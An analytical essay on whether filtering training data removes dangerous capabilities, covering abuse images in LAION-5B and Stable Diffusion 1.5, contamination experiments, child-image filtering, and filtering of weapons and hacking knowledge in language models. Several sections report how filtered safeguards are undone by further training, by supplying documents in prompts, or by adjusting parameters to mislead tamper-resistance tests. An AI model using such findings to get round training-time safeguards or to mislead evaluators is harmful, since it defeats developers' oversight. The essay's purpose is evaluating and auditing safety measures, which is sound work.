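An audit can show that a dataset contained abuse images, but not what an image generator learned from them. Researchers can't lawfully test this directly in most places, so the best evidence comes from experiments with legal images. In those experiments, small amounts of leftover material affected the models, but the unwanted ability remained even after researchers removed every flagged image.

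### Two explanations for Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that offenders have used the model widely.

Until December 2023, researchers thought image-generation models made abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photos of children. Then Thiel's team found actual abuse images in the training data. Fortune wrote that these images had made it easier for AI systems to produce abusive pictures. Thiel's report is more cautious. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it says the images do not necessarily affect a model drastically beyond its ability to combine the two concepts, but that their presence "likely does still exert influence". It also says that repeated copies of one picture are a problem because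 they reinforce images of specific victims.

Thiel told Hendrix that the early models could produce such material because their training data included abuse images, as well as ordinary images of children and adult sexual images. He also said that researchers still needed to study how the material had affected training. Thorn likewise names both the abuse images and the mix of ordinary images of children with adult sexual images as causes. It is therefore still unclear how much each contributed.

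Deleting a few thousand links to abuse images, as LAION did in 2024, would make later models much safer if those images contributed most of a model's ability to generate such material. If a model can instead gain that ability by combining what it learns from other sexual images and ordinary pictures of children, the deletion would leave the ability largely intact, and a developer would have to remove either sexual images or pictures of children altogether.

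### Evidence that would separate them

The clearest test would compare two generators that are identical except that only one was trained with the abuse images. If both could produce such material equally well, the ability to combine other concepts would be enough to explain it. Repeating the comparison without adult sexual images in either training set would show how much the abuse images contribute on their own.

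*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that US federal law does not protect researchers or companies who run such tests. Cost is another obstacle, even for lawful subjects. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal experiment, which trains a series of models on more and more pictures of a concept until one can reproduce it, and estimates that this could cost $10 million for a single concept.

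Later versions of Stable Diffusion provide weaker evidence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of the model and finds that filtering sexual content from the training data coincided with less use of the model for such content. This suggests that the training data matters, but the versions also differed in other ways, and users may have had other reasons to avoid the filtered ones.

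*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a lawful way to assess how far someone has fine-tuned an image generator on abuse material, without generating images. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of similar examples. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was instead trained on abuse images scattered among billions of others. These probably left a much fainter trace, so the method may not settle how much they affected the model.

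### Training with a set share of unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million AI-generated pictures. A classifier flagged 96,000 of these (1.2%) in nine categories, such as nudity, violence and weapons. The researchers removed the flagged pictures to make a clean version, and added duplicates of them to make versions with 5% and 9.6% flagged pictures. They did not train or test on illegal material.

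Each model then received 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe pictures, and the same classifier judged the results. The researchers also trained a larger model on the first two versions. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training.)

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, 1.2 billion parameters | Unsafe outputs, 3.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
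| 1.2% | 20.6% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 25.5% | not tested |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | not tested |

Tripling the model's size made almost no difference. The first 1.2% of contamination added about four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would have missed the contamination.

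The shape of this curve means that an imperfect filter gives less benefit than its recall would imply. In a smaller test, halving the unsafe share from 1.2% to 0.6% lowered the unsafe rate from 20.0% to 18.4%, while removing all the flagged images lowered it to 15.6%. A filter with 50% recall would therefore have given about 37% of the benefit of a perfect one. That figure is rough, because it comes from one training run at each level.

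Training runs do vary. The researchers trained five models on the clean data and five on the 1.2% version, and tested each model five times. The clean models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%, and the contaminated ones between 21.6% and 22.0%. Every clean model did better than every contaminated one, so the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than the first table suggests. (In the published table of these runs, the first row and the first column contain the same numbers, which looks like a copying error. The clean models still do better if one ignores both.)

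Friedrich and colleagues also put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of a million, which raised the unsafe rate from 20.6% to 26.2%. They conclude that the proportion of unsafe images matters, not the number. But all the models trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller dataset used each unsafe picture about 26 times, compared with about three times for the larger one. A safer reading is that the result depends on what share of the pictures used in training are unsafe. In this experiment, a dataset eight times as large, with eight times as many missed images, did not produce a worse model.

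The effect also varied by category.

| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Outputs in this category at 0% | Outputs in this category at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% |

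Nudity and sexual content made up 42% of the unsafe training images but accounted for about 65% of the increase. The researchers suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to learn what it looks like, whereas whether a picture is hateful often depends on context. The explanation for self-harm may be simpler, since the 1.2% dataset contained only about 190 such pictures.

### Why the rate is not zero without unsafe images

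The researchers had used only one classifier to clean the dataset. At least two of three other classifiers flagged about 80,000 of the remaining pictures, almost as many as the 96,000 removed. The researchers therefore trained another model only on pictures that all four classifiers had passed. Its unsafe rate was 13.6%, within the range of the earlier clean runs, so pictures the first classifier missed explain little of the 16.6%.

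Using AI-generated training pictures doesn't explain it either. A model trained on 1.5 million filtered real images from MONET had a higher rate, 23.1%.

Part of the ability came from the generator's text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers. Other developers had already trained it on other data, so the filtering did not affect it. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 9.6%.

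Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the generator combining elements that appeared separately in safe training images. For example, it could combine knives, people and red paint into a violent scene. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe the process directly. Some of the images counted as unsafe may be false alarms, since the four classifiers' estimates for the same clean model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

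These results make combination a plausible explanation for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they don't show that its abuse images had no effect. The lowest contamination level tested, 0.6%, is about 35,000 times the share of confirmed abuse links in LAION-5B.

### Removing every picture of a child

If models can combine concepts they learned separately, a developer has to remove one of those concepts from the training data. Thorn and other child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this filtering works. It filtered out images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than sexual conduct.

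They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, using hand-labelled samples from two datasets of captioned web images. The best detector for LAION-Face, a set of pictures with human faces, would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process it all, so they filtered the dataset with a faster one.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children missed by the best detector | 6.1% | 7.6% |
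| Other pictures it wrongly flagged | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| Pictures of children missed by the filter used | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |

By these figures, pictures of children fell from about 7% of CC3M to 0.6%, and from 12% of LAION-Face to about 2%.

The researchers then trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered datasets. They used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images, reasoning that glasses, like nudity, change a person's appearance. They asked people to judge the generated pictures.

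After filtering, the children in the pictures looked several years older, but producing the stand-in took only a few more attempts than before. Creţu told Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that this was "not hard enough to stop a determined user". When the researchers trained the filtered models further, most of the remaining protection disappeared.

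Creţu and colleagues also tested whether a perfect filter would do better. They simulated one by choosing a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained, so the model had never seen it. The model could not draw the character until it was trained further. They conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to a model that stays on a company's servers and none to one that anyone can download.

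Using pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse images may make filtering look less effective than it is. Glasses are common, and some children in the leftover pictures presumably wore them, so the filtered models may have been trained on the exact combination they were later prompted to produce. Abuse images differ much more from ordinary pictures of children, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to produce them may differ from its ability to produce the stand-in. On the other hand, they expect filtering to be easier to circumvent in models trained on larger datasets, because more pictures of children would remain.

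Filtering also had side effects. The filtered models drew mothers as older women, and the one trained on LAION-Face had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

### When a residue matters

A model can learn a concept that makes up a tiny share of its training data. Verma and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, including 1.5, on hundreds of faces and art styles, and compared how well the models reproduced each one with how many pictures of it were in the training data. The models began to imitate a face or style recognisably when the data included about 200 to 600 pictures of it.

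Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on about 2.3 billion captioned images, so 200 to 600 pictures is between 0.00001% and 0.00003% of its data. LAION's figure for the confirmed abuse links in LAION-5B, 0.000017%, falls within that range. The small percentage is therefore poor evidence that the model learned nothing from those images. That doesn't show that the model did learn from them, because pictures of a celebrity share a face and usually a name in the caption, while abuse images show different victims under unrelated captions. The estimate of 200 to 600 pictures also assumes that every picture of a concept has the same effect on the model.

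The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether the number or the proportion of pictures matters because the experiments measured different things. Friedrich and colleagues studied broad categories across a whole dataset, while Verma and colleagues studied particular names and styles. A generator learns to connect pictures with words, so a few hundred pictures can be a negligible part of the dataset but most of the training examples for one name.

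Filtering a broad category down to a few hundred pictures would require extremely high recall. LAION-Face contained roughly 4.1 million pictures of children, so leaving only 200 would take a recall of 99.995%. The best detector reached 92.4%. Nobody has shown that the threshold for "child" is similar to the threshold for a particular face, but the gap in recall is so large that the exact threshold hardly matters.

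Related material can make up for missing examples, though not always. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that basic diffusion models struggle to combine concepts when the result is far from anything in their training data, but suggests that latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, may do better. In simpler tests with colours and shapes, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that training on more combinations helped more than training on more pictures of each combination. If this also holds for large models, a small but varied set of leftover images could teach a model more than many copies of one picture. The copies would still raise the risk that the model reproduces a particular victim's image.

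Finally, the value of a better filter depends on who can train the model further. Anyone with a downloaded copy can train it on examples that the filter removed, so higher recall does little to stop a determined person. Further training can also reduce the benefit of filtering by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, the clean model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% and the 1.2% model's rose from 20.6% to 26.6%, which narrowed the gap from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control further training and retest the model afterwards, so it has more to gain from a better filter.

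## What the audits imply for filtering hazardous knowledge

Some AI developers argue that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because they removed the relevant text from its training data. This argument holds only if the filter caught nearly all of that text, the model can't learn enough from what remains, and nobody can supply the missing knowledge later. The audits of C4 and LAION-5B showed that developers can badly misjudge what their filters miss. The audits didn't test what a language model learns from what filters miss, but three teams have since compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

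### Deep Ignorance and its 98% recall

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to keep out "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They flagged any document that contained at least two of the 6,178 scientific terms on their blocklist. The stronger version of the filter deleted every flagged document, about 34.5 million of the 410 million web documents in the main training set.

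The blocklist caught 98.2% of the target documents in a test set, with a precision of 44%. Most of those documents were scientific papers, or papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. Only 1,027 of the 10,809 were web pages, and the researchers had chosen these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them. The published figures support this, since recall is 98.0% without the web pages and both percentages work out to about 194 missed documents. The test shows that the blocklist recognises papers and rewritten papers, but it didn't measure recall on ordinary web pages, which make up the main training set.

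That matters because the target material was not rare. A language model judged about 11% of some 75,000 flagged web pages to be on target. If that share holds for all the flagged documents, the filter removed about 3.9 million target documents. With recall r, the number left behind is

3.9 million × (1 − r) / r

| Recall on web pages | Target documents left |
|---|---|
| 98% | 80,000 |
| 90% | 430,000 |
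| 70% | 1.7 million |

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on the target topics. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Three other language models got more than half of them right after seeing only the four possible answers. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

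| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, without the 405 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | |

In the second format, the filtered model did no better than chance. In the first, it stayed ten points above chance, which could come from clues in the answers, general knowledge of biology, or documents the filter missed. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

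The test also favours the filter, because the blocklist terms came from a collection of papers that includes the ones behind the benchmark's questions. A dangerous subject that the benchmark's makers overlooked would probably be missing from both the blocklist and the test, so the model could contain a good deal of information about it and still score at chance.

Filtering held up well against attempts to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of target papers, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much computation, but they expect good training data to be hard to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

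The filter gave no protection when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, because the filtered models then answered questions about the paper well. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can therefore still help someone use it, though the extra help may be small, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model.

### Anthropic's classifier

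In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% and caused no significant drop on ordinary tests. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance.

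They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write some. It produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and the harmless ones by answering ordinary questions in chemistry and biology. On this set the classifier they chose had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter with an F1 of 0.94 could have a recall anywhere from about 89% (if every flag was correct) to 100%. That range is wide for a claim that knowledge is missing, since a filter with 89% recall misses 11 times as many hazardous documents as one with 99%.

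A larger problem is that scores on the synthetic documents didn't predict how well a filter worked. The best of the six classifiers, with an F1 of 0.96, took too much compute to run on the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the cheaper one, but the combination slightly raised the harmful score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it was the kind they wanted to remove, but this checks only precision, not how much harmful text the filter missed.

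They didn't test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison for a much larger model in October 2026. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to let anyone download it. Moonshot then ran its own test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws.

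| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal, the new training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. With it, the score still rose by 47.7 points, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. The removal had a somewhat larger effect than these figures suggest, because scores near 100% have little room to move. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved about four-fifths of the tasks, so it plainly hadn't lost the ability to hack.

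Part of the reason is that Moonshot AI filtered late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company removed security-related data from this later training but not from K3's original pretraining. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

The removal may also have missed some material, and much of the hacking skill may come from being good at programming. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) notes that the company kept the model's general coding skills, which is understandable because people buy it to write software. Someone who understands a program deeply can often see how to break it, so a filter that preserves that understanding is unlikely to remove all hacking ability.

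Moonshot's stated aim was that an open model should not advance the limit of what the best available models can do, and by its own count a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7%. The filtering may well have served that aim. But Moonshot's statement that it removed the hacking data does not establish what the model can do, and Moonshot never claimed that the model couldn't hack.

### What makes the new claim harder to support

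LAION found links to suspected abuse images in its dataset by comparing image fingerprints. No equivalent method exists for dangerous ideas, because two people can describe the same laboratory procedure without sharing a sentence. An auditor of a text filter therefore needs another classifier or an expert reader, and both make mistakes.

Hazardous knowledge may also appear in a few lines of a document about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned basic French from short phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. A filter that judges whole documents will either keep a short hazardous passage or delete it along with a lot of harmless text around it.

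It is also much harder to say what counts as hazardous knowledge than what counts as child sexual abuse material. People can disagree about the age of the person in a photograph, but they broadly agree on what they are looking for. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by using a benchmark's topics as their definition, which is fine for an experiment but not for a company that has to decide what to filter from its model's training data.

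A vague category such as "harmful content" also lets readers assume that a developer has filtered more than it has. A company could truthfully say it had filtered its data for harmful content after using the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested, which look for slurs, sexual words and toxic language, not weapons. Of the sentences that passed all four filters but that Meta's Llama Guard classified as unsafe, 6.7% fell in its category for indiscriminate weapons.

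The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, is an example of this. It lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future. Weapons are not on the list, but a hurried reader could miss this because the heading refers to filtering for harmful content.

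Outsiders found the problems in C4 and LAION-5B because anyone could download the data. Most companies that sell language models keep their training data secret, so their filters could have the same faults and nobody outside the company would know.

### What makes it easier

Modern classifiers use context, so they could avoid many of the errors caused by C4's blocklist. It is less clear how much they improve recall on hazardous text, because the published tests used papers, rewritten papers and synthetic documents.

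Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge also usually delete what they flag, which avoids LAION's handling failure but not its detection failure. *Deep Ignorance* is a partial exception. In the weaker version of its filter, a classifier reviewed documents that the blocklist had flagged in a late stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. The researchers then replaced the deleted documents with more of the cleared ones, which was a sensible way to ensure that the model still saw enough science. But if the classifier wrongly cleared some target documents, the replacement would have added more of the same kind. This did little harm in practice, as that model scored 26.8% on the test with separately rated answers, compared with 24.4% for the strongly filtered one.

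Finally, a developer can tolerate a filter that misses some hazardous text, since one missed virology paper, unlike one abuse image, probably does no harm. But it is hard to say how many missed papers would. Small amounts of missed content did affect image generators, and there is some evidence that they affect language models too.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, filtering out the Spanish stories except for a set share that they deliberately let through. The models' ability to predict Spanish text rose quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. A language is an unusual target for filtering, because every Spanish story teaches much the same words, while papers on dangerous biology may each cover something different. Still, the result suggests that a filter that catches 98% of hazardous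 documents may provide less than 98% of the benefit of removing them all.

### The case for trusting a tested model

A defender of filtering could reply that developers, unlike researchers who study abuse images, can lawfully test what the trained model has learned by asking it questions. If the model answers no better than chance, it hardly matters whether the filter missed 80,000 documents or 430,000. C4's developers borrowed a word list made for a search box, and LAION kept most of what it flagged, so their failures are poor evidence about teams that build a filter for one subject and then test the result.

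There is also good evidence that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Some of their filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical words and phrases within them. An unfiltered model would have needed about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match the largest one trained with the finer method. Both factors grew with model size. Labelling errors made the filters less effective, but the researchers could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which also deleted more harmless text.

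This strong argument shows that an imperfect filter can still be useful, but not that a model trained on the filtered data would lack the hazardous capability.

A factor of 30 means that the filtered model does about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. If the filtered subject were weapons, that would be reassuring only if the unfiltered model were harmless. The filtered models also kept improving on medical text as they grew, though more slowly. A large enough filtered model could therefore become more capable in a hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one that already worried people.

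The experiments are small, too. The largest model in Rathi and Radford's study had 1.8 billion parameters and those in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training against the unwanted subject, also used medicine as a stand-in and models of about a billion parameters. It warns that the trends may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous abilities. Kimi doesn't settle the question either, because Moonshot filtered only the later training data. Settling it would require training a very large model on filtered data from the beginning and comparing it with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, which would be extremely expensive.

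The argument is most convincing when the developer wants to remove specific facts that appear in few documents, because a model can't easily guess them. It is much weaker for skills like hacking, which develop from abilities the developer wants to keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the harmless data that a filter lets through.

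O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which filtered web text for general harmfulness, rewrote some unsafe pages and added examples of refusals. That combination cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the filtered variants didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models did. A model can write abusive text without precise knowledge, so removing such text from its training data protects much less than removing a rare fact.

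### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer lets an outsider read documents drawn at random from the filtered data, and the outsider finds nothing hazardous. If the prevalence of hazardous documents is p, the probability of finding none in n documents is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the prevalence is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three.

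If an auditor reads 10,000 documents and finds none hazardous, the upper bound on the hazardous share is 0.03%. C4 has 365 million documents, so up to about 110,000 of them could still be hazardous. To bring the bound down to 1,000 documents, the auditor would have to read about 1.1 million, which would take about nine years of full-time work at a minute per document.

Finding no target material in 10,000 filtered documents is stronger evidence that a filter works if the material was common before filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter removed roughly 3.9 million target documents from a corpus of 410 million. If a random sample of 10,000 from the remaining 375 million contained no target documents, at most about 113,000 would be left in the filtered corpus, and the filter's recall would be at least 97%. Such a sample would fill the gap in the published test, and a few people could read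 it in about a month.

The most dangerous documents are probably rare. Suppose that only 4,000 documents in the original corpus would really help someone make a weapon. Even with no filter, a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain 0.1 of these on average and would contain none nine times out of ten. A clean sample would therefore be almost worthless as evidence that the filter worked.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every hazardous document, which is unrealistic. If the reader recognises a share s, the bound becomes

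3 / (n × s)

If s is 80%, the number of documents rises from 110,000 to about 137,000. The average can also hide gaps in a reader's knowledge. A reader who knows bacteria but not viruses may recognise nearly all the documents about bacteria and almost none about viruses, which is a worse problem because adding more documents will not fix it.

Auditors can find more misses by searching where they are likely than by reading documents at random. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* required two blocklisted terms, so documents with exactly one are an obvious place to look. Auditors could also run a classifier that the developer didn't build and read the documents it scores highest. Thiel's team found abuse images in LAION-5B by this sort of targeted search, but auditors still need random samples to put an upper bound on how much hazardous content remains.

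### What a checkable claim would disclose

The three teams published quite different amounts of information about their filters.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Anthropic's experiment | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Topics of a public benchmark | Weapons text, defined in a written policy | Security-related data |
| Reported accuracy of the filter | 98% recall, mostly on papers and rewritten papers | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents | None |
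| Reported share of data removed | 8.42% of documents in the main training set | None | None |
| Unfiltered model for comparison | Public | Internal | Internal |

Outsiders could check a claim about missing knowledge only if the developer first said exactly what the filter was meant to remove and gave examples of borderline documents it kept. "Cyber-related data", for example, could mean only working attack code or every page that mentions a password.

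The developer would then report the filter's recall on documents that independent experts labelled. The documents should come from the raw data, including pages the filter passed, because any filter would have perfect recall on a test set drawn only from pages it flagged. They should also include plain-language pages, forum posts and other languages if the model trains on them.

Developers should also report how much material they flagged, how much of it they kept, and why. LAION's 175 million flagged images show how much flagged material can stay in a dataset. Publishing these counts would take almost no effort and would reveal nothing dangerous.

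The removed text is harder to disclose. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues asked developers to document what their filters excluded, but nobody should publish a collection of the most dangerous documents on the web. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed text as a precaution, even though their target was fairly harmless. But they released their filtering code, and the corpus they started from is public, so others could reconstruct much of what the filter removed. They explain that they could be relatively open because the knowledge they filtered was only a stand-in. A company that filters real weapons information would need to show the removed text to vetted auditors in a secure place, much as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviews images that researchers are not allowed to see. The same auditors would also need to sample and search the remaining data.

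The last step is to test the trained model, preferably alongside an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, since a low score alone may only mean that the model is weak. The tests should cover topics not used to build the filter. If the developer claims that the protection holds after further training or when prompts contain relevant documents, the tests should include those conditions too.

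Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean, although researchers often treat it as a sign that the model never had the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a counterexample using the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers adjusted the unfiltered model's parameters so that it relearned more slowly than the filtered one, without changing its answers or removing any knowledge. They also proved that complete filtering doesn't by itself determine how hard a model will be to retrain, so clean data doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

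Outsiders do test finished models. NIST, the US standards institute, tested Kimi K3 on a series of exploit-writing tasks and found it more capable than the previous best open model. Such tests need no access to training data, and for a user worried about hacking they are more informative than any account of a filter. But they can't show why a model fails a task, and the reason may be only that the testers didn't find the right prompt.

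Access to the training data lags well behind. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they evaluated the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still found that model cards often leave out the amount of data filtered. None of the three teams discussed here describes an outside audit of its filtered data. A developer may have allowed a private audit, but an unpublished one does little to support a public claim.
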